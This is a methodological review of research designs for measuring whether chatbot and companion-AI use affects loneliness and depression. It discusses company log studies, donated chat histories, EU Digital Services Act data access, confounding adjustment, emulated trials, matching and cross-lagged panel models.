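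Phang and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues in this way and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. McCain and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that people sought emotional support, advice or companionship in 2.9% of conversations with Claude. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

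The main strength of these company studies is coverage. When a behavior makes up half a percent of conversations, a survey of 1,000 people will include very few who do it often. But their coverage is incomplete, and Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who said they were under 18, the age group whose social use worries people most.

Labeling errors can greatly distort the measured share of rare topics. Suppose 114 of 10,000 messages are about relationships or personal reflection, and the labeling software correctly flags 80% of them (91) but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,886 (99). It would report 190 messages, or 1.9%, when the true share is 1.1%. If the software instead missed half of the personal messages and never wrongly flagged any others, a reported 1.9% would mean a true share of 3.8%. Companies should therefore publish how often their software makes each kind of error, because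 a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether it overcounts or undercounts.

A company's records also cover only its own product. One user may stop talking to ChatGPT at night because she has met someone, and another because he has moved to Replika, but their records will look the same. The logs also don't measure how lonely users are, or how lonely their friends are. OpenAI's survey addressed part of this problem by asking users directly, but it covered only people who chose to answer.

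### Donated histories

In data donation, users request their own records from a company and give them to researchers. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to the personal data that companies hold about them. The method also works outside Europe. Half of the donors in Karnam and colleagues' study lived in the United States.

Karnam and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They accepted only people with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations over at least 90 days. Participants received $5 for donating their conversations, $2 for a survey and a few dollars more for optional files. The resulting dataset, InVivoGPT, contains 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026.

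The InVivoGPT donors wrote their messages before they had heard of the study, so they couldn't adjust what they wrote for the researchers. WildChat, an older and much larger collection, comes from a free chatbot service whose users knew the operators would share their conversations. Nearly 95% of its 2.6 million users had only one conversation. Even its most active users exchanged fewer than half as many messages per conversation as the InVivoGPT donors.

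Histories this long can show how use changes. The share of Karnam and colleagues' donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Some of that rise may come from people using ChatGPT more. If 5% of a person's messages are companion-like, they have a 40% chance of sending at least one in a month with 10 messages, and a 72% chance in a month with 25. A better measure is the average share of each donor's exchanges that were companion-like, which rose from 5.7% to 9.1%. That is still a substantial increase, although the labels matched human judgment only 72% of the time.

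The time between the first and last messages in a conversation can overstate how long someone used the chatbot. Conversations in InVivoGPT lasted 16.6 hours on average but contained only six exchanges, so people must have left and come back. Someone who writes at 9:00, 9:04 and 9:10 a.m. and again at 9:00 p.m. has a 12-hour conversation but only about 10 minutes of use. Adding up only the short gaps between messages, such as those under 10 minutes, gives a better estimate, and researchers should check whether their results depend on the cutoff.

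Donated chat histories are more useful when researchers also survey the donors. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, who also completed an eight-question depression questionnaire. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms talked about loneliness or isolation in 2.2% of their conversations, compared with 0.8% for the others, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. They also had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others.

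Some of these findings would be almost impossible to get from a questionnaire. In conversations about health or mental health, for instance, ChatGPT pointed people toward professional help about equally often whether they had more symptoms (16.9%) or fewer (16.0%). Few users could have remembered how often it did this, which bears directly on whether people seek professional help.

But the questionnaire covered only the two weeks before the survey, while the conversations went back much further. Sehgal and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether people's symptoms had changed as they used ChatGPT. They also couldn't tell whether people were using it instead of human support or in addition to it. Researchers could avoid the timing problem by asking members of an existing panel study to donate their chat histories. If the study had measured members' loneliness every year since before 2022,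 the histories would supply the missing record of use.

### Who donates, and what they give away

Donors are not typical users. In InVivoGPT, 61% were men, 30% paid for ChatGPT, and only 4 of the 300 were 65 or older. The 100-conversation minimum excluded people who tried ChatGPT and gave it up, including any who found it a poor substitute for company.

Willingness to donate probably depends on the contents too. Someone who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about an affair may be less willing to hand over the file than someone who asks for recipes, or may delete those conversations first. Donated histories may therefore understate personal use. But people who volunteer for paid online studies may spend more time alone at a computer than most, which would have the opposite effect. Researchers could at least ask everyone who refuses a few questions about their use and loneliness, and compare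 their answers with the donors'.

The histories also contain personal information about people who never agreed to share it. Karnam and colleagues found that information about family and friends was among the most common kinds of personal data. The researchers didn't collect the file with names and contact details. They keep the rest on secure servers and will delete everything within three years of finishing the project. Deletion protects the donors, but it also prevents anyone from checking the results later.

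Both teams used OpenAI's models to label the conversations. Karnam and colleagues point out that this disclosed nothing new to OpenAI, which already had the messages. A more private design would run the labeling software on the donor's own computer and send the researchers only counts, such as the number of personal conversations each week. The researchers couldn't check those labels against the text, so they would still need a small group of donors willing to share their full conversations.

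Sehgal and colleagues concluded that their predictions of depression from language alone were far too weak for screening. Given one person with at least moderate symptoms and one without, their best model ranked the person with symptoms higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is relevant to the concern that a company or employer could use such histories to pick out depressed users.

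### Browser extensions and phone records

A browser extension, a small program that people add to their web browser, can record which sites they visit and for how long. It covers ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI, as well as what people do online when they aren't using a chatbot. Researchers can confirm that someone never visits a chatbot site without relying on what that person reports. One study of household browsing records, which we discuss under spillovers, depends on this kind of data.

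The main limitation of a browser extension on a laptop is that it misses conversations in phone apps, which may well be the most personal ones. Phones record the minutes spent in each app every day, and participants can send researchers a screenshot of this record. The screenshots give a fairly accurate measure of time spent but don't show what people used the chatbot for.

Extensions can also copy the conversations themselves. ShareGPT, an early public collection, came from an extension that let users share ChatGPT conversations of their choice. People tend to share what is funny or impressive, so the collection doesn't represent ordinary use well and can't show how one person's use develops. An extension that copied everything would solve this, but people who knew it was running might have their most private conversations elsewhere.

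A sensible design would ask everyone a short survey question and collect phone screenshots from most participants and full chatbot histories from those who agree. Researchers could then use the records from the smaller groups to judge how far to trust the data from the larger ones.

### A legal right to company data

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its Article 40 requires them to give outside researchers access to data. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe two forms of access. Article 40(12) lets researchers at nonprofits use data that anyone can see on the service, without formal vetting. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers use non-public data, but only if their project helps people understand a "systemic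 risk" to society or judge the company's response to it.

The detailed rules for vetted access took effect on October 29, 2025. Researchers apply through an online portal and disclose their funding, any conflicts of interest and their plans for protecting the data. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, vets the researchers and sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. OpenAI's EU subsidiary is in Ireland, so requests for ChatGPT data would go through the Irish media regulator.

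Pierri, Araujo and colleagues took part in a pilot of this process, and in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) they say they expect it to be slow. Researchers don't know what data companies have, so they may not know what to ask for. Companies also have larger legal departments than universities do. And researchers often need data to win a grant but need a grant to pay for requesting data. Still, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

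On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which brought a generative AI service under these rules for the first time. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives the companies four months from notification to comply, "by January 2027". A same-day summary, MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), gives the end of November, which is too early because four months from August 31 runs to the end of December. As of early December 2026, researchers therefore can't yet use Article 40 to demand anything from OpenAI.

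It is also unclear whether the designation covers ordinary chat. The law defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that lawmakers had already asked in December 2025 whether search and conversation count as one service or two. According to the compliance company Kaamel, the Commission had not yet published its decision in September 2026, so its full reasoning was unknown.

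Vermeulen and Lemoine note that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, and that these are only some of ChatGPT's users there. They say the decision does not appear to separate search from chat. By contrast, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messaging. They still see a case for treating chat as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search.

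Whether the designation covers more than search matters a great deal for research on social behavior. Mental well-being is among the risks the law covers, so a study of loneliness is arguably the right kind of project. But someone who tells ChatGPT about a breakup usually isn't searching the web. If the designation covers only search, vetted researchers could learn how ChatGPT chooses news sources but almost nothing about companionship. Access to public data won't help either, since these conversations are private.

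If chat turns out to be covered, researchers could learn much from totals, without reading anyone's messages. For example, they could ask how many people in each country and age group use ChatGPT daily and what share of conversations are personal. They could then use the totals to weight donated samples. If daily users made up 60% of donors but only 20% of all users, each daily user would get a weight of one third and each other donor a weight of two. Weighting corrects only for characteristics that the company records, so it would not fix a shortage of donors with embarrassing chat histories.

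The August decision gave researchers who study companion chatbots no access to data from Replika or Character.AI, because ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to receive a designation.

### Independence when a company controls the data

Several platforms told Pierri and colleagues that they would rather not share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and let the platform test them. The main precedent for that arrangement is Meta's collaboration with outside academics on the 2020 US presidential election, and people still disagree about how well it worked.

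In that project, academics and Meta researchers designed experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including a trial that paid people to leave the platforms for a few weeks. Meta's staff ran the experiments and handled the raw data. The academics took no pay from Meta, registered their analysis plans in advance and had the final say over the text of the papers, and Meta had no right to block publication. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, still called the arrangement "independence by permission" and concluded that researchers need laws such as the DSA.

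The sharpest dispute is over an experiment that replaced some users' normal Facebook feed, which an algorithm arranges, with one that showed the newest posts first. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so the algorithm appeared to protect users from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later found that Meta had made temporary emergency changes to the algorithm around the election, which reduced misinformation in the normal feed during part of the experiment. They argued that the paper on the experiment could mislead readers about how Facebook works at other times because it left out these changes.

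In the study's defense, Meta had spoken publicly about emergency measures in 2020, and the paper included a warning that its results might not hold in other circumstances. The experiment was also a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were in those months. The defenders have the better case on whether the result was correct. But readers wanted to know about Facebook's usual algorithm, so the paper needed to explain how unusual that autumn's version was. Advance registration and control over the text couldn't prevent this problem, because both concern the analysis rather than the product, where the problem lay.

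Chatbot companies change their products more often than Facebook changed its feed in 2020, and the changes can affect what researchers want to measure. Suppose OpenAI and a university study whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier, and halfway through OpenAI makes the model less likely to encourage long personal conversations. The study might find no harm, and readers would assume the result also applied to the earlier version. An agreement for such a study should require the company to give the researchers a dated list of every change to the model, its instructions and its safety filters, and allow them to publish it. Outside researchers should also hold a copy of the anonymized data, so a second team can repeat the analysis without asking the company's permission.

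## Confounding when users are compared with non-users

The cheapest way to study chatbots and loneliness is a cross-sectional survey, in which researchers question people once and compare those who use chatbots with those who don't. Such a survey can show a large gap in loneliness between the two groups even when chatbots have no effect on it.

If chatbots appeal more to lonely people, users will be more likely to be lonely than non-users even if using a chatbot changes nobody's loneliness. For example, if 300 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 40% of lonely people use a chatbot compared with 20% of everyone else, there are 120 lonely users (40% of 300) and 140 other users (20% of 700). So 46% of the 260 users are lonely, compared with 24% of the 740 non-users (180 people). Users are almost twice as likely to be lonely, and a larger survey would estimate this misleading difference more precisely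 without correcting it.

The gap disappears if researchers know who was lonely before chatbots came along and compare users with non-users who were alike at that time. All 300 people who were lonely then are still lonely, whether or not they use a chatbot, and none of the other 700 has become lonely. This comparison is the simplest form of adjustment, and regression models do much the same for several characteristics at once. But someone who answers a single survey in 2026 can't reliably report how lonely they were in 2022.

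### How users differ from non-users

Age, like earlier loneliness, may confound the comparison, because young adults use AI more and, in many surveys, also report more loneliness. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people and found that the odds of daily AI use among those aged 65 or over were about a quarter of the odds among those aged 18 to 24.

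People who live alone have more empty hours and nobody at home to ask. Illness keeps people at home and gives them questions to ask a chatbot. Remote work leaves people with less company and keeps them at a computer all day. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots for *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. Many had started during a period of loneliness or remote work. One had lost a partner and chose a celebrity character whose personality was similar to the partner's.

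Bereavement could lead to both loneliness and chatbot use, but not every life event affects both. In a panel study described in PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, people tended to feel less socially connected four months after a breakup, but they didn't use chatbots more. Breakups therefore couldn't explain a link between social disconnection and chatbot use in that study.

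Perlis and colleagues found no correlation between how often people used social media, another plausible confounder, and how often they used AI. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre suggested that the two may attract different people. Only 20% of participants reported using social media daily, which is surprisingly low for American adults, so the survey may have measured social media use poorly. Adjusting for a badly measured confounder removes only part of its influence.

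Confounders can also hide harm. About 34% of daily AI users in the survey had a household income of at least $100,000, compared with 18% of other respondents. Richer people tend to be less depressed, so a raw comparison would make AI use look healthier than it is.

### Adjusting for the wrong thing

Adjusting for every variable in the questionnaire can bias the comparison between users and non-users if one of those variables is itself a result of chatbot use.

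If chatbots make people lonelier by keeping them from their friends, a researcher who adjusts for time with friends will remove the harm the study was meant to detect, because the adjustment compares users and non-users who see friends equally often. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their repeated survey of Character.AI users by treating time with other people as something through which chatbot use might affect well-being.

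Adjustment can also make a chatbot seem to have an effect when it has none. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, a coin toss decides who uses a chatbot, and half do. In each half, 50 people are ill, and they are the only ones who are lonely. Loneliness is therefore 50% in both halves, and the chatbot has no effect on it. Chatbot users and ill people stay in every evening, while everyone else goes out. A researcher who wants to hold social life constant compares only the people who stay in. That group includes all 100 users, half of whom are lonely, and the 50 ill non-users, all of whom are lonely, so the chatbot seems to cut loneliness in half.

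The safest rule is to adjust only for characteristics that people had before they started using chatbots, but researchers often can't tell which those are. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. The study first circulated as *The Rise of AI Companions* and was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. About 12% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner".

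People who mainly sought companionship scored 0.48 lower on well-being than the rest. The paper reports this as a standardized figure, but judging by the other numbers in the model, it is probably in points on the original 1-to-7 scale. If so, the gap is a little over a third of a standard deviation, based on the spread of scores on the individual questions.

That estimate adjusts for how intensely people used chatbots. The intensity scale covers time spent, but it also includes questions about whether people are proud to tell others about their chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. Seeking companionship probably increases such attachment, and contented people may be more likely to say they are proud. Intensity would then be a result of both companionship and well-being, as staying in was a result of both chatbot use and illness, and adjusting for it would exaggerate the gap. When the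 researchers adjusted for the number of close friends and relatives instead of intensity, the gap was 0.22, with an interval that extended almost to zero.

Researchers should adjust for the number of friends if people with few friends turn to chatbots for company. But if using chatbots causes people to lose friends, this adjustment hides part of the harm. Researchers can't tell which happened from a single survey, so the smaller figure isn't necessarily the right one.

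The study also included no non-users. It compared people who wanted company from Character.AI with people who mostly wanted entertainment, information or novelty, so it can't show whether any of them would be better off without a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues state that they can't establish cause, but others have reported the findings as causal. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, a news item from the researchers' own university, opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". The OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, presents the same survey as a case in which use "directly led to psychological harm".

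### Daily AI use and depression

Perlis and colleagues ran one of the largest surveys on AI and mental health. In April and May 2025, they asked people how often they used AI and gave them the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. Participants came from commercial survey panels that anyone can join, and the researchers weighted the answers so that the sample resembled the US population.

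About 10% of participants used AI at least daily. After adjustment for age, gender, education, income, race and type of area, people who used it every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. With an SD of 6.7 points, these differences are about 0.16 and 0.13 SD. Daily users also had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression.

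The heaviest users were no worse off than those who used AI once a day. This is weak evidence against a harmful effect that grows with use, although the two estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. The largest difference was 1.38 points among people aged 45 to 64, although the abstract singles out younger users. There was no significant association among those aged 18 to 24, but that group included only 214 daily users.

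Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with AI making people depressed, depressed people using AI more, or neither. They did not adjust for past psychiatric diagnoses. Someone who has had depression for ten years may well ask ChatGPT about it every night, and that person's answers would add to the association in the survey even though the depression came first.

### Emulating a trial

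The same team then tried to get closer to cause and effect with a method called target trial emulation. Researchers describe the randomized trial they would like to run, then imitate each part of it with data that already exist. For chatbots and loneliness, the steps could be:

1. Decide who could enter the trial, for example adults who don't yet use a chatbot regularly.
2. Measure their loneliness, health, work and living arrangements.
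3. Fix a "time zero", when each person either starts regular use or doesn't, and begin counting outcomes from then.
4. Weight the two groups so that they looked alike before time zero.
5. Measure everyone's loneliness at the end, including people who changed their habits, and correct as far as possible for those who dropped out.

*How work hours affect well-being* follows a similar order with data from 24,579 New Zealanders. It measured their circumstances in one survey, their working hours in the next and their well-being in a third, so that the hours could not have affected any control variable.

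Time zero, the point when follow-up starts, matters because without it a study can select people by what happened to them later. If researchers counted as users only those who kept using the chatbot for six months, they would leave out everyone who quit sooner because it made them miserable.

The weighting in step 4 replaces the coin toss, as the example of 1,000 people from the start of this section shows. Each person gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of being in the group they are in. Lonely people had a 40% chance of using a chatbot, so each of the 120 lonely users counts as 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 people, for a total of 300. Everyone else had a 20% chance, so each of the 140 other users counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 people, for a total of 700. Non-users get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.6 if they are lonely and 1 ÷ 0.8 if they are not, which also produces 300 lonely people and 700 others. Loneliness is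 now 30% in both groups, so the false effect disappears.

Like other forms of adjustment, weighting works only for confounders that researchers have measured. Even in medicine, where weighting is popular, researchers still disagree about whether it can reproduce the results of real trials, according to *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*.

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, used three waves of survey data from June 2024 to January 2025 to compare people who used AI at least several times a week (15% of the 19,099 participants) with people who used it less or not at all. At follow-up, the frequent users' depression scores were 0.18 points lower (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59), which was not a significant effect. The researchers also found no sign that some kinds of people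 reacted differently from others.

Taken at face value, the interval rules out an average harm of more than about 0.6 points, or 0.09 SD if scores varied as much as in the 2025 survey. The gaps of 0.86 and 1.08 points in that survey fall outside the interval. The comparison is rough, because one study compared daily users with people who never used AI and the other used several times a week as its cutoff. But it still suggests that most of the earlier gap didn't come from AI making people depressed. Perlis and colleagues now think such findings "may have arisen from confounding", according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*.

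The main weakness is that only 3,109 people, or 16%, returned for the follow-up. Suppose AI makes 20 of 100 frequent users 5 points more depressed and leaves the other 80 unchanged, so the true average harm is 1 point. If depressed people lose interest in surveys, perhaps 1 of the 20 returns, along with 16 of the 80. The average change among those 17 people is 5 ÷ 17, or about 0.3 points, so the study would miss most of the harm. Researchers can give more weight to returning participants who resemble the missing ones, but only in characteristics recorded before people dropped out, which can't show who became depressed afterward.

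Many frequent users had probably also been using AI for months before the first survey. Their starting scores would already reflect any harm from that use, so the study would miss it. Perlis and colleagues conclude that AI is "unlikely to cause increased depressive symptoms among most US adults". That conclusion is too confident for a study that lost 84% of its participants, and it covers all kinds of AI use, most of which isn't social.

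### Matching Replika users with other people

Matching is another way to make the groups comparable. Researchers find non-users who resemble each user and discard people who have no counterpart, instead of weighting everyone. Exact matches on dozens of characteristics are rarely possible, so researchers usually match on a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with those characteristics would be a user.

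Yuan and colleagues applied this to public posts on Reddit, a discussion site divided into topic forums. They selected 3,451 people who had posted in the main Replika forum and used phrases such as "my Replika". The comparison group had posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about films and cute animals. They estimated each person's propensity score from how often the person posted, the words they used and how often they expressed loneliness or distress. They then sorted people into narrow bands by score and compared Replika users with members of the comparison group in the same band. Suitable counterparts were available for 1,984 Replika users.

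The next step was a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among users. This removes any difference between the groups that stays the same over time, even an unmeasured one. Relative to the three comparison groups, the share of users' posts that expressed loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points over the year after their first post in a Replika forum, and the share that expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points.

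These results are worrying, but the matching was loose. It reduced the largest difference between the groups on any characteristic from 0.42 SD to 0.23 SD. That meets a common standard of 0.25, but is still more than twice the drop in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI. The results also depended on the comparison group. In the matched comparison without the second step, Replika users expressed 15% more depression than people in the film and animal forums, but not significantly more or less than people in the voice-assistant forums.

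The relative rise in loneliness came mostly from declines in the comparison groups. In the paper's before-and-after figures, lonely language hardly changed among Replika users (+0.03, apparently as a proportion of the starting level), while it fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in the other groups. Perhaps Replika users would also have become less lonely if they hadn't used it. But matching alone can produce the same pattern. A film fan who posts as many lonely messages as a typical Replika user may be having a bad year, in which case he will probably post fewer the next year, whereas someone who is always lonely would not show that drop.

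Yuan and colleagues also treated a person's first post in a Replika forum as the start of use, but that post may have come months after the first conversation. Some people may have first posted because something had gone wrong. In February 2023, a month into the study period, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, which distressed many users. Posts from those weeks would partly show the effect of losing a companion rather than having one.

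Difference-in-differences also can't remove a confounder that changes around the same time as chatbot use. If a man's wife dies in March and he joins a Replika forum in April, his posts will be sadder than the year before, regardless of Replika's effect on him. People who join a forum where others talk openly about loneliness may also write about it more without being any lonelier.

### Looking for confounding that nobody measured

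A negative-control outcome is something that chatbots can't have affected but that the same hidden differences between users and non-users would affect. If the two groups differ on it, the comparison is biased.

Loneliness measured before chatbots existed is a good check for confounding. Suppose people who use ChatGPT are 0.20 SD lonelier than non-users today, but survey data from 2019, three years before its release, show that the same people were already 0.15 SD lonelier. ChatGPT can't have caused that earlier gap. If the hidden differences between the groups matter as much now as they did then, only the remaining 0.05 SD could be due to ChatGPT. Replika came out in 2017, so a study of Replika users would need loneliness data from before that year.

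If there was no gap in 2019, lasting differences such as shyness or chronic illness are less likely to explain a later one. A more recent cause could still explain it, such as a job loss in 2025 that led someone both to withdraw from friends and to talk to a chatbot.

Researchers can apply the same logic to a type of chatbot use that shouldn't affect the outcome. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, overall use of generative AI was unrelated to depressive symptoms after adjustment. Students who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms (a standardized coefficient of 0.039), but so did those who used it for programming (0.057) or help with writing (0.060). Programming help is unlikely to cause depression, but students under pressure may need more of it. If differences between students can produce the association of 0.057 for programming, they can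 also produce the 0.039 for companionship.

In the American survey, by contrast, Perlis and colleagues linked personal use of AI to more depressive symptoms, but not use for work or school. This makes a general habit of sitting at a computer a less likely explanation, but depressed people could still be turning to AI for personal reasons.

A different approach is to ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced a measure of this, the E-value, in 2017:

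E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR, the risk ratio, is how many times as likely the outcome is among users as among non-users. Perlis and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 1.29, which overstates the risk ratio because moderate depression was common in their survey (about 26%). The square root of the odds ratio, the usual approximation, gives a risk ratio of about 1.14. The E-value is therefore 1.14 + √(1.14 × 0.14), or about 1.5.

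To explain away the whole association, a hidden factor would have to be about 1.5 times as common among daily users and make depression about 1.5 times as likely, even after the researchers' adjustments. Either link could be weaker if the other were stronger. Fairly weak confounding would therefore be enough. For example, a history of depression might make someone four times as likely to be depressed now. If 27% of daily users and 20% of other people had such a history, that difference alone would account for the result.

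The E-value can't show whether a confounder strong enough to explain away the association exists, and several weak confounders can together produce as much bias as a strong one. It also addresses only confounding, so even a very high E-value doesn't rule out bias from participants who drop out or misreport how much they use chatbots.

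## Following the same people over time

A panel study questions the same people repeatedly over months or years. Researchers can then see whether people were lonely before they turned to a chatbot or only afterwards. They can also compare each person with their own past, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, even those nobody measured. The difference-in-differences analysis of Replika users also does this.

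Both advantages depend on how researchers analyze the answers, and the most popular method makes poor use of the second.

### A simple lagged model

That method is the cross-lagged panel model. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, cites a review of 270 articles in which it accounted for more than 90% of the models used to study how two things influence each other over time. For chatbots and loneliness, it consists of two equations:

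loneliness now = a + b × loneliness last time + c × chatbot use last time + error

chatbot use now = d + e × chatbot use last time + f × loneliness last time + error

In the first equation, *a* is the general level of loneliness in that survey, which might be higher in winter. The carry-over term, *b*, describes how far people who were lonelier than others in the previous survey are still lonelier now. The error term covers everything else that affects loneliness.

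Researchers care most about c, which measures how strongly chatbot use predicts later loneliness among people who were equally lonely at the previous measurement. If c is 0.05 SD, someone who used chatbots 1 SD more than an equally lonely person in January should be 0.05 SD lonelier in May. In the second equation, f measures the reverse: how strongly loneliness predicts later chatbot use among people who previously used chatbots equally. Both c and f can be above zero at once.

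### Lasting differences between people

The weakness of this model is that a single earlier score is a poor guide to how lonely someone usually is. The same problem may have affected the matched Reddit users. Suppose Anna and Ben both score 6 on the three-item loneliness scale in January. Anna usually scores 4 but is having a bad month. Ben always scores 6 and, like many people who have been lonely for years, talks to a chatbot most days. By May, Anna is back to 4 and Ben is still at 6. Because their January scores were equal, Ben's heavier chatbot use appears to have left him 2 points lonelier than Anna, even though chatbots had no effect on either of them.

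This false effect can be large. Say that half of the variation in both loneliness and chatbot use comes from one lasting trait, such as shyness, and the other half from passing circumstances, and that neither affects the other. Loneliness now then has a correlation of 0.5 with earlier loneliness and with earlier use, and those two also have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The model's estimate, in SD, is

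c = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5²) = 0.33

None of that change is real, yet it is more than three times as large as the drop in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI.

The problem also appears in real data. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* applied the model to randomly chosen pairs of variables with correlations between 0.20 and 0.70 from a large panel study. The model produced significant "effects" in 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in published research.

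Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that lasting differences can even give an effect the wrong sign. Their solution, the random-intercept model, first splits each score into three parts:

loneliness = everyone's average in that survey + the person's usual distance from the average + a temporary deviation

The model splits chatbot use in the same way and then applies the lagged equations only to the deviations. Ben's loneliness deviation is zero in both months, while Anna's is 2 points in January and zero in May. The coefficient c now measures whether people who use chatbots more than they usually do are lonelier than they usually are at the next survey. The model needs at least three surveys, as *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* notes.

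Even this model fails when a confounder changes over time. *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models* (Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 people under 960 combinations of settings in which neither variable affected the other. The model still produced false effects whenever a condition influenced both variables and lasted from one survey to the next. An illness that kept someone at home for a year could influence both loneliness and chatbot use in this way.

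Sorjonen and colleagues suggest running the analysis backwards as a check. If chatbot use makes people lonelier, among people who end up equally lonely, the heavier users should have started out less lonely. When they tried this on a published study of self-esteem and eating problems in 1,856 Dutch teenagers, the backwards analysis contradicted the study's conclusion.

Researchers still disagree about which model to use. *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) reports that defenders of the simple model say many theories are about long-lasting differences between people, which the random-intercept model sets aside. For example, if a man has talked to Replika every night since 2020 and it has made him permanently lonelier, a panel that starts in 2025 will record steady use and steady loneliness. The random-intercept model will count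 both as part of what he is usually like, so it won't detect the harm.

That objection is right, but the simple model is still unreliable. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (Lucas, 2023) found that under realistic assumptions the simple model was very likely to produce effects that didn't exist. Traits such as shyness plausibly influence both loneliness and chatbot use, so a positive result from the simple model alone is weak evidence that one affects the other. The best way to detect lasting harm is to start following people before they use a chatbot.

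### The gap between surveys

Dormann and Griffin (2015) point out in *Optimal Time Lags in Panel Studies* that the size of c also depends on how long researchers wait between surveys. If a month of heavy chatbot use makes people 0.10 SD lonelier, and half of the remaining effect fades each month, only 0.006 SD is left after four months. A study with a four-month gap would almost certainly miss the effect, even though people were lonelier for several weeks.

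Dormann and Griffin conclude that the best gaps between surveys are usually quite short and call for more "shortitudinal" studies. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran one for *How AI Companionship Develops*, in which 110 users of AI companions talked to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their view of the new chatbot had begun to resemble their view of their own companion. Weekly surveys work well for attitudes like these but less well for friendship, because friends may take months to stop inviting someone who keeps staying in.

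A badly chosen gap between surveys can make a harmful effect look beneficial. Suppose chatbot use makes people lonelier immediately and only while it lasts, but researchers compare use at one survey with loneliness at the next. Someone who uses a chatbot unusually heavily around the second of three surveys will be lonelier at that survey and back to normal by the third, so a rise in use comes just before a fall in loneliness. According to the lecture notes *Reciprocal relationships, reverse causality, and temporal ordering*, an analysis that compares people with themselves in this way will on average find an effect half the true size and with the opposite sign.

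### Four surveys in a year

The best-known panel study of social chatbot use, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), surveyed 2,149 adults up to four times over 12 months. According to PsyPost, half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia. In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, including for company and for advice on life decisions. They also rated how emotionally isolated they had felt and answered broader questions about social connection.

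Between 26% and 30% of participants reported using chatbots socially at each survey, so unlike many studies, this one included plenty of people who didn't. The frequency of social use didn't change significantly over the year.

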